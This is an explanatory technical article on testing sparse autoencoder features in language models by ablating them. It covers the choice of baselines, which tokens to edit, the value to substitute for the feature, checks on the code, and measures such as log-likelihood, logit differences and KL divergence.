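# Validating sparse autoencoder features by ablation and showing the effects in a feature browser

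## Sparse autoencoder features and why examples alone do not validate them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a larger set for each input piece. Each direction, together with its activation on each piece of the input, is a feature, and researchers name features by reading the texts on which they are active. Feature ablation tests whether the larger network uses a feature. The researcher removes the feature's contribution from the activations, runs the later layers on what remains and measures the change. A feature browser is an interactive site with a page for each feature that shows its activations on example texts and other evidence about it. One such site, Neuronpedia, hosts the features of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma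 3 language models.

Most of the examples come from language models, which work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activation vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each change it based on the preceding text. The model uses the last vector to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

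### From neurons to features

Studying a network by working out what each neuron stands for often goes badly, because a neuron, which is a single number inside a layer, can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works tolerably well if few features are present at once.

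Polysemantic neurons can also lower a model's loss without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. In their example, four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on in the first two contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

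Researchers now disagree about how much real neurons mix unrelated meanings. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons have one main job and that people had studied them with poor tools. For example, Cammarata argues that a much-cited vision neuron, active on cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the preliminary estimate is roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately). thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the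 essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Separately, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. This work weakens the old case for SAEs, that neurons are hopeless to interpret, but a named unit needs testing whether it is a neuron or an SAE feature.

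An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x on one token and computes an activation for every feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds the features back together:

x ≈ b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

The number f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and the vector d_i is its decoder direction. The reconstruction error is the part of x that the right-hand side does not reproduce.

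There are usually far more features than entries in x. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. With that many directions there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector, and the training loss has to choose among them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average over tokens of

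‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activation, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. (Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder direction, the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.) Suppose that x − b_d is the vector (3, 4). Directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with activations 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it just as exactly with activation 5. The penalty favours the second description, which uses one feature in place of two.

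Sparsity comes with a larger reconstruction error in large models. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could remain in the error.

Later variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

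### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but doesn't name it. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record where the feature is active, and collect the passages with the highest activations. A person, or more often another language model, then looks for what the passages have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure for beginners. For one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, the label is fairly obvious because the top passages are about seeing the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, about the fort beside it and about a park next to it.

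The label fits weaker activations less well. Templeton and colleagues found that the same feature also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A label based on the top passages may not describe these weaker activations, so researchers test how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), prediction scores fell significantly when the test used only randomly chosen fragments and left out the top ones. Part of the drop occurs because a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, which leaves few activations to predict.

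Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the Dart programming language, particularly certain Dart packages, activated it strongly. A second feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

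Better labelling can repair mistakes like these, but it cannot show whether the model uses the feature. An activation vector reflects both the input text and the layers' processing of it, and an SAE will learn regularities from either source. If a word recurs often enough, the SAE may learn a feature for the pattern it leaves in the activations, even though no later layer uses that pattern.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model write the labels, and scored each label by whether a language model could use it to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, labels for features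 from the random networks scored about as well as labels for features from the trained ones. A control in which every token received fresh noise in place of its usual vector scored near chance, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

Features from trained networks did, however, become more abstract in deeper layers, whereas those from random networks did not and tended to be active on only one token or a handful. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model with shuffled weights. Their result was more reassuring, because they could make little sense of the features apart from single-token ones, such as one for "file". Model size seems to explain much of the disagreement, since Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. In both studies, a label such as "active on the word *file*"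 could be accurate for a feature of a network that has learned nothing.

Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that naming a feature from examples is correlational, and that even an accurate description of when the feature is active cannot specify what changes in the computation when someone suppresses it.

### Downstream effects as independent evidence

Bricken and colleagues argue for examining a feature's downstream effects. An ordinary SAE trains only on activation vectors from one place in the network, so its objective does not include the later layers, the logits or the next-token loss. Correlations in the text can explain why a feature is active on a recognisable kind of passage, but not so easily why removing it makes the model worse at predicting that kind of passage, because that depends on later layers the SAE was not trained on. When the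 effect of removing a feature matches the text it is active on, as with the Arabic-script feature whose removal lowers the probability of Arabic-script tokens, the match is evidence about the model.

The main evidence for a feature's label is that ablating the feature changes the logits in a direction that fits the label. A change in the logits is not enough by itself, because later layers pass on much of what reaches them, and removing a large enough vector from almost any network, trained or not, will change its logits. But there is no reason to expect the change in a random network to fit the label.

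The independence holds only for SAEs trained in the ordinary way. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to keep the model's output distribution the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Because the objective of such an end-to-end SAE includes the output, it is less surprising and less informative to find that its features affect the output. In the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed about 69 active features per token, while an end-to-end SAE needed about 28 for nearly the same increase in next-token loss. Many of the ordinary SAE's features must therefore help rebuild the activation vector without mattering much to the prediction, which is a reason to test ordinary features one by one.

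"Ablation" has another meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse because they appear in the same papers. In an ablation study, researchers remove part of their own method, such as a loss term or a data-cleaning step, and measure how much worse the method performs. Feature ablation instead removes a feature from a trained model's activations while the model runs. Liu and Deng do both. They set a feature's activation to zero and measure the change in a logit, and elsewhere they write of "ablating" one of their three criteria for classifying features, meaning that they classify with only the other two.

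### What an effect leaves undecided

A feature's label can be wrong even when ablating the feature has an effect. Templeton and colleagues separate two claims: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. If removing the Dart feature made the model worse at predicting Dart code, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature, but the label "web development instructions" would still be wrong. To find that error, one would have to check which predictions got worse.

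An effect also does not show that the feature is a natural unit of the model, one that a second SAE trained on the same activations would find again. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in several models, the features with the largest effects were less likely than random features to have a close counterpart in SAEs trained from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much ablating them raised the loss. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features drawn at random.

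The cause is a few enormous activation values, which in the middle layers put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, as long as the parts of those features that point elsewhere cancel out, and each training run learns a different set. Ablating one feature in the set breaks the cancellation, and the loss jumps. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation in four models by removing only the parts that point elsewhere, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. The later layers do react to the ablation, but that doesn't show that the model was using the feature, since the feature is largely an accident of one training run. Two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recurred. In the affected models, training the SAE with the dominant direction removed brought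 the figure to between 73% and 99.5%.

Training an SAE on too little data can also leave it performing well but with features that are not very repeatable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

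Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful that natural units exist. They argue that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, then increasingly large SAEs should recover more of that set while keeping the most common features. They found that about 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had matches in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector rather than predicting the next token. Their result is decent evidence that some features are stable, but it doesn't show whether these include the features with large ablation effects in a language model.

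## How to ablate one feature

Ablating a feature takes two runs of the model on the same text, one with the feature's contribution in place and one without it. The runs are identical up to the SAE's layer, so the researcher can compute that part once and save the activation vectors. The encoder gives the activation of feature i on each token. The researcher multiplies it by the feature's decoder direction, subtracts the product from the activation vector and runs the remaining layers:

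```
x = run_up_to_sae_layer(text)      # one vector per token
f = encode(x)                      # activation of every feature on every token

for each token t:
    x_edited[t] = x[t] - f[t][i] * d[i]

before = run_remaining_layers(x)
after  = run_remaining_layers(x_edited)
effect = measure(after) - measure(before)
```

The line inside the loop is the ablation formula, which replaces x with

x − f_i(x) d_i

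and leaves the rest of the vector alone, including the other features' contributions and the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues ablated features this way in 2023, but the formula in their appendix has a misprint, d_j where it should have d_i. In their notation j numbers the tokens and i the features, so anyone who copies the formula literally will subtract the wrong direction.

The measure can be a logit, a probability or the loss, and the choice needs its own discussion. A probability is easy to interpret. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised the probability to 0.403, an effect of +0.054, so the feature had been suppressing the answer. Ablating a different feature barely changed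 the probability, although the vector removed was four times as large. The size of the removed vector is therefore a poor guide to the effect, and measuring the effect requires running the later layers.

In ablation, the feature's own activation determines how much to subtract, so there is no strength to tune as there is in steering. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing ablation. A few choices remain, and some of them can change the result.

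### What to compare the ablated run with

A second way to build the edited vector is to set the feature's activation to zero and run the decoder on the remaining activations. The result lacks both the feature's contribution and the reconstruction error, so the difference between a run with this vector and the unedited model combines the effects of removing both.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the mistake. Let x = (3, 1), with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), activations 2 and 1, and no bias. The reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction error is (0.4, 0.2). Suppose the rest of the model computes a single logit, equal to the first entry of its input minus the second. The table shows the result of removing feature 1. In its last column, the logit also passes through a ReLU.

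| Comparison | Vector before | Vector after | Change in logit | Change with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept in both runs | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| Reconstruction in both runs | (2.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −2 | −1.8 |
| Original against ablated reconstruction | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | −2.2 | −2 |

The first two comparisons are sound because the two vectors in each differ by exactly 2d₁. They give the same answer whenever the rest of the model is linear. With the ReLU they give −2 and −1.8, because the logit starts at 2 in one and 1.8 in the other, and the ReLU stops it at zero in both. The later layers of a real model are far from linear, so the two baselines can disagree there too, and anyone who publishes an effect should state which baseline they used.

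The mixed comparison is off by −0.2 because removing the error also lowers the logit by 0.2. For a feature that is inactive on this token, it would give −0.2 instead of the true effect of zero. With the ReLU, it gives −2, the same as when both runs keep the error, but only because the ReLU hides the extra drop.

In real models, the mistake can be much larger than the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablated sets of features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by subtracting the sum of their contributions from the activation vector, which keeps the reconstruction error. For one set they studied closely, this sum averaged only 5.7% of the activation vector's length. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original vectors, and at that similarity the reconstruction error is at least 46% of the original vector's length. A mixed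 comparison would also have removed this error, which is about eight times as long as the vector under test.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) addresses the same problem in image models by adding the difference between the modified and unmodified reconstructions to the original vector. This avoids decoding the modified activations directly, which would let reconstruction error obscure the intended change. The decoder is linear, so the parts shared by the two reconstructions cancel, leaving the feature's direction times the change in its activation. For a full ablation, this is the formula above.

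Both sound baselines are in use. Delisle and Tan compare two reconstructions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do the same when they study single features, arguing that the original activation would bring in the error. That is a good argument against the mixed comparison, but it doesn't favour reconstructions over keeping the error in both runs. Hoang and colleagues keep the error in both runs when they ablate whole sets of features.

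Keeping the error is the better default for a feature browser because the "before" predictions on the page then come from the model people use. A model running on reconstructions usually predicts worse, even before any feature is ablated. However, part of a concept may be in the error and remain after the ablation. In the example, the error still has a component of 0.4 along d₁ after feature 1 is removed.

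The mixed comparison is easy to make by accident. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual of a software library for SAEs, demonstrates ablation with an SAE attached to the model. Unless the user turns on `use_error_term`, the attached SAE passes on only its reconstruction. Another example in the guide, for the library NNsight, also returns the reconstruction without the error. Both examples are valid, and the matching baseline for them is a run with the SAE attached and nothing ablated. Using the plain model's output as the baseline instead gives the comparison in the third row of the table.

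### Which tokens to edit

The pseudocode edits every token in the text. A researcher can also edit a single token, and the results can differ because of attention, the step in each layer that copies information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. Suppose the SAE reads the output of layer 12 and the researcher edits only token 5. Tokens 1 to 4 stay the same in every layer because attention doesn't copy information from later tokens to earlier ones. Token 5 is different from layer 12 on. Later tokens are unchanged at layer 12 but can change from layer 13 on, if attention copies information from token 5 into them.

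Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature on every token. The effects were simple to interpret because their model has one layer, and its only attention step comes before the neurons that the SAE reads. Editing one token's vector at that point can therefore change only the prediction for the next token. In their example, a text has three tokens A, B and C, the feature is active on B, and ablating it makes C less probable. They colour B to show the activation and underline C to show the effect.

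In a deeper model, ablating a feature on every token combines the effects of ablating it on each one. The loss on the fiftieth token may rise because the feature was active on the forty-ninth, or because it was active on the third and attention carried its effect forward. To separate these effects, the researcher can ablate the feature on one token at a time and look at all the later predictions. This takes a separate run for each token where the feature is active, but most features are active on few tokens. The activations need to be computed only once. Within the SAE's layer, an edit on one token doesn't affect other tokens, so the order of the edits doesn't matter.

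Many experiments measure only the prediction after the prompt and edit only the final token. This works well if the feature is active there. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active on the final token in at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model must spot certain trigger words and answer with the label the prompt assigned to them. Ablating nine features of a TopK SAE on the final token alone reduced the model's accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%.

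For features chosen in other ways, an edit on the final token can miss the feature's entire effect. Guo and colleagues selected features in four models by the statistical association between their activations and the model's answers, giving 756 feature-task pairs. In 213 of these pairs, the feature was never active on the final token, so ablating it only there would have had exactly zero effect. Removing it from the whole prompt had a non-negligible effect, as estimated from gradients. It makes sense to edit the whole context first, and then single tokens if the question is where the effect comes from.

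Guo and colleagues edit every position except the first. This makes sense in many models because the enormous activation values that make some large ablation effects unreliable often occur on the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The 62 features that reconstruct that direction are active almost only at that position. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so skipping the first token does not solve the problem in every model.

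Image models use patches instead of tokens, and the patches have no sequential order, so an edit to one can spread to all the others through attention. *From Activation to Intervention* restricts each edit to the patches where the feature is mainly present, to avoid unintended changes in largely unrelated parts of the image.

### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting the whole contribution sets the feature's activation to zero. More generally, the researcher can replace the activation with any value r:

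x − (f_i(x) − r) d_i

Zero ablation uses r = 0. Mean ablation uses the feature's average activation over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses the feature's activation on another input.

Zero ablation suits a feature that is rarely active, because zero is its normal value. If a feature has activation 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.005. Where the feature is active, zero ablation removes 5 and mean ablation removes almost as much, 4.995. On the other 999 tokens, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation adds 0.005 of the absent feature. Guo and colleagues encountered this side effect. Zero ablation made no edit at the final token in hundreds of their pairs, but mean ablation shifted the vector there even where the feature was inactive.

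For a dense feature, one that is active on most tokens, mean ablation is a better test than zero ablation. Suppose a feature is active on every token, with activations between 9 and 11 and a mean of 10. During training, the later layers always received about 10 units of the feature's direction. Zero ablation removes all of it and leaves a vector unlike any that real text produces, so the loss may rise sharply even if the model never uses the difference between 9 and 11. Mean ablation keeps the 10 units and removes only the variation, which is the part that carries information about the text.

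A 2026 blog post shows that zero and mean ablation can disagree badly when zero is an unnatural value. Its author trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The author then ablated the layer's attention heads (the parallel units that do the copying in an attention step) one at a time and measured the feature's activation to find which head drives it.

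Replacing the output of head 3 with zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, far more than for any other head the post lists, and the author had half drafted a write-up of head 3 as the feature's source. But replacing the same output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%, and the apparent circuit disappeared. The two methods gave similar results for a second feature in the same SAE, whose activation fell by about 30% under both when the author ablated head 6.

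The likely explanation is that an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero, so later parts of the network react unpredictably when it does. The mean-ablation result is compatible with many heads each contributing a little, or with several heads that are each sufficient alone. The experiment covers only one model and one layer, and it doesn't test resampling. It is still a good warning about heads and dense features, but it applies less to a feature that is inactive on 99.9% of tokens, because zero is that feature's usual value.

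A comparison by Delisle and Tan suggests that zero and mean ablation often rank SAE features similarly. They first used zero ablation to count how many of the top 50 features have a counterpart in other training runs. When they repeated the count with mean ablation, the proportion changed by at most 4 percentage points in each of nine models. The two methods could still pick different top-50 features, but the comparison shows no sign of the reversal seen with heads.

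With resampling, the choice of tokens made a much larger difference. Delisle and Tan drew replacement values from other texts, 16 times per feature. In one version, they replaced the activation on every token, and the replacement could be zero. In the other, they replaced only positive activations, always with other positive ones. For GPT-2, 4% of the top 50 features under the first version had counterparts, compared with 83% of the top 50 under the second, so at most 10 features can be on both lists.

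The two versions measure different things. When zeros are allowed, the value drawn for a rarely active feature is usually zero, so the first version is close to zero ablation on tokens where the feature was active. It also occasionally activates the feature on tokens where it was inactive. The second version randomly changes how strongly the feature is active but never removes it, so it tests whether the model uses the feature's strength and would miss a feature that matters only by being present or absent. It also doesn't fully avoid the problem of unrepeatable features, since in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% of the top 50 had counterparts under this version.

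Zero ablation is the sensible default for a browser in which most features are sparse. It needs no reference texts or random draws, and it makes no edit at tokens where the feature is inactive. Mean ablation is also worth running for features that are active on a large share of tokens. If a large effect under zero ablation disappears under mean ablation, it probably comes from removing the constant part of the feature's activation.

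### Why the encoder runs only once

After the edit, the pseudocode runs the remaining layers without rerunning the encoder. This is especially important with a TopK SAE. Suppose k is 2 and the three largest candidate activations on a token are 5, 3 and 2.9. The encoder keeps only 5 and 3. If the researcher removes the feature with activation 5 and repeats the selection, the feature with activation 2.9 takes its place. The measured change then results from both removing one feature from the reconstruction and adding another.

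To avoid this, SAELens edits the activations after the encoder has selected them. Hoang and colleagues likewise set one activation to zero and pass the rest to the decoder unchanged, for TopK and other SAEs.

Encoders that don't fix the number of active features have a milder form of the problem, because decoder directions overlap. In the example with x = (3, 1), suppose the encoder computes feature 1 as the ReLU of x·d₁ − 1 and feature 2 as the ReLU of x·d₂ − 1.6. On the original vector this gives 2 and 1, as before. On the edited vector (1, 1), feature 1 is zero, but x·d₂ has fallen from 2.6 to 1.4, so feature 2 is zero too. Decoding these new activations would remove both features and change the logit by −1.8 instead of −2. In trained SAEs, the ablated feature may not even become zero, because the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's directions, as Bricken and colleagues found.

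The model runs on the activation vector, and the SAE's feature activations are needed only to calculate what to subtract from it. Running an encoder after the edit is useful at a later layer that has its own SAE, for seeing which features there have changed.

### Checking the code

Ablation code can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers, so it should be tested on a few cases with known answers. The simplest test is to ablate a feature on a text where it is inactive. The formula then subtracts zero, so both runs do the same arithmetic and the effect must be exactly zero. A small constant effect for every inactive feature, like the −0.2 in the example, usually means a mixed baseline. Mean ablation fails this test even when the code is correct, because it sets inactive features to their mean activation.

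The result is exactly zero only if the two runs also round in the same way. Rounding can differ when the same text goes through the model in a batch of a different size. Splitting x into reconstruction and error and adding them back together may also not give exactly x, especially with 16-bit numbers. Subtracting f_i(x) d_i directly from x avoids this second problem. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* counts an ablation only if its squared effect is at least 10⁻⁸ of the squared size of the unedited output, which means the effect is at least 10⁻⁴ of the output's size.

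An effect of exactly zero is also suspicious if the feature *is* active. One possible cause is computing the reconstruction error after the edit instead of before it. The error then contains the contribution the researcher just removed, and adding it back restores the original vector. Another is a function that cuts off the output. In a small test model with a ReLU at the end, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a steering effect of exactly 0.0 where it should have been positive, because steering had pushed the output in the wrong direction, into the range that the ReLU sets to zero.

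Very large activations can exceed the range of a number format. When Delisle and Tan removed the top 50 features of Qwen-2.5-7B together, the computation overflowed in float16, which cannot hold values above 65,504. They repeated it in bfloat16, which is less precise but has a much wider range.

The model must also produce the same activations the SAE was trained on. According to SAELens, a common way of loading a model changes its weights in a way that may break the SAE, so it is better to load the model without that processing. An inactive feature would still pass the zero test with the changed weights, so it is worth checking separately that the reconstruction error is as small as the SAE's publisher reports.

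Scale is another common source of mistakes, because many SAEs train on rescaled activations and the feature's contribution is then in the rescaled units. The SAE in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which reads an image model, subtracts the mean vector from each token's vector and divides by a constant α. Ablating a feature in the model's own units therefore means subtracting α f_i d_i. If α is 20 and the code leaves it out, the ablation removes only a twentieth of the feature and almost every effect looks weak.

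Code can mishandle the length of the decoder direction in the same way. A feature with activation 2 and direction (1, 0) contributes the same as one with activation 4 and direction (0.5, 0), so doubling a feature's activation and halving its direction must leave the ablation effect unchanged. If the effect changes, the code has probably rescaled the directions to length 1 without adjusting the activations. Guo and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each activation by the decoder direction as the SAE stores it, and by the activation scaling factor if the SAE has one. In a TopK SAE, the rescaling test has to come after the encoder selects features, because doubling an activation earlier could change which features the encoder keeps.

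## How to measure and estimate the effect

The size and sign of an ablation effect depend on the chosen measure. A negative effect means that removing the feature lowered the measure. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of SAE features that stay inactive on inputs where they should be active, uses the same convention. When the measure is the loss, a positive effect means that the feature was helping, because removing it raised the loss.

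### The probability of the correct token

Bricken and colleagues record the change in log-likelihood for every token in the text. The log-likelihood is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. If an ablation lowers the correct token's probability from 0.40 to 0.10, the effect is ln 0.10 − ln 0.40 = −1.39.

The log-likelihood changes little when the model is almost certain of the correct token. If that token's probability, p, falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-likelihood falls by only 0.009, although the probability of a wrong token rises tenfold. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 2.3 because they compare the probability of the correct token with that of all the others together.

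| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-likelihood | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −1.39 | −1.79 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | −0.009 | −0.009 | −2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.009 | −2.30 | −2.31 |

The last two rows have the same change in probability and in log-odds, but their changes in log-likelihood differ by a factor of about 250. Log-likelihood is the right measure of how much the model's performance on the text depends on the feature, since a probability of 0.99 is still an excellent prediction. Log-odds are better for finding out whether the feature was pushing towards the token at all.

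Averaging the log-likelihood effect over tokens can mislead in two ways. First, effects with opposite signs partly cancel. In one short text, ablating the Arabic-script feature made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop, because the feature lowers the probability of punctuation that other scripts share. Second, averaging dilutes the effect of a sparse feature. An effect of −1.39 on one token in a thousand, with none elsewhere, raises the average loss by only 0.0014. It therefore helps to keep the effect for each token and to report separately on the text where the feature is active.

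### Logits and logit differences

A change in one token's logit is hard to interpret by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an ablation lowers every logit by 3, the measured effect on each is −3, but the predictions stay the same. The difference between two logits avoids this problem. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and, unlike a probability, does not level off when the model is nearly certain.

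Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how ablating each feature changed the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely alternative capital. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect on the answer "Boston", so those features are not important to every sentence about Bryant.

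The difference between two tokens' logits doesn't show effects that change both equally. For example, a feature that leads the model to name some city may raise "Sacramento" and "Albany" by the same amount. Templeton and colleagues found that, depending on the comparison token, the top features could be broadly related to trivia questions or geography, and they suspected that these features steer the model towards answering with a city at all. Comparing the logit for "Sacramento" with the average of all the logits would still show the effect of such features. Reports of a logit difference should therefore state which token's logit was measured and what it was compared with.

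### The whole distribution, later features and accuracy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities at once. If P(v) is the probability of token v before the ablation and Q(v) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

summed over the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens 0.3 and 0.2, and the ablation swaps the last two. The correct token's log-likelihood does not change, but the divergence is 0.04. This makes it useful for finding features whose effect nobody has guessed in advance.

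The divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether the feature was helping or which tokens it favoured. It also gives little weight to rare tokens. If one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.0007, although that tenfold rise could be the effect you would expect from the feature's label.

Converting a divergence or a loss into a percentage requires a reference point, and a poor choice makes the percentage misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions. The SAE preserved 98.2% of the performance that the model loses when the whole activation vector is set to zero. But the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the vector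 does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. A single feature's effect, given as a share of the same damage, would nearly always look negligible.

An ablation can change the model's internal state without changing its output much. To detect such changes, the researcher runs a second SAE at a later layer, with and without the ablation, and compares its feature activations. The comparison can show which later features depend on the ablated one, even when other parts of the model compensate before the output. It misses changes in the second SAE's reconstruction error, and the later features' labels also need validation.

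Thresholds also distort the size of these changes. In a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1, a fall in pre-activation from 1.01 to 0.99 turns the feature off, so the recorded change is −1.01. A fall from 5 to 4 is fifty times as large but is recorded as −1. In a TopK SAE, one later feature may also replace another among the k active features.

Task accuracy is the easiest measure to explain and the least sensitive. It changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong. The ablation that made "Turkish" more probable in Gemma-2-9B did not change the top-ranked answer, so accuracy would have stayed the same. Guo and colleagues also steered features selected by statistical association, adding or subtracting up to each feature's maximum activation. The top-ranked first token of the answer changed in only 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. But a tiny effect can change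 the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. Accuracy is most useful when the researcher expects an ablation to break a behaviour and tests it on many examples, along with an unrelated task that the ablation should not affect.

### Logit weights

All these measures require running the model. Logit weights instead estimate a feature's effect on every token's logit from the model's weights alone, by tracing the feature's decoder direction through to the output. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the SAE takes neuron activations as input, and the feature adds f_i d_i to those activations. The matrix W_down converts neuron activations into a contribution to the residual stream, the vector to which each part of the model adds its output.

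Before the output there is a layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales the result. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, which they write as π. The rescaling isn't linear, because it depends on the size of the vector, so they approximate it with a diagonal matrix L of fixed scaling factors. Finally, the matrix W_unembed converts the vector into one logit per token. Multiplying all of these together gives the logit weights of feature i:

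w_i = d_i W_down π L W_unembed

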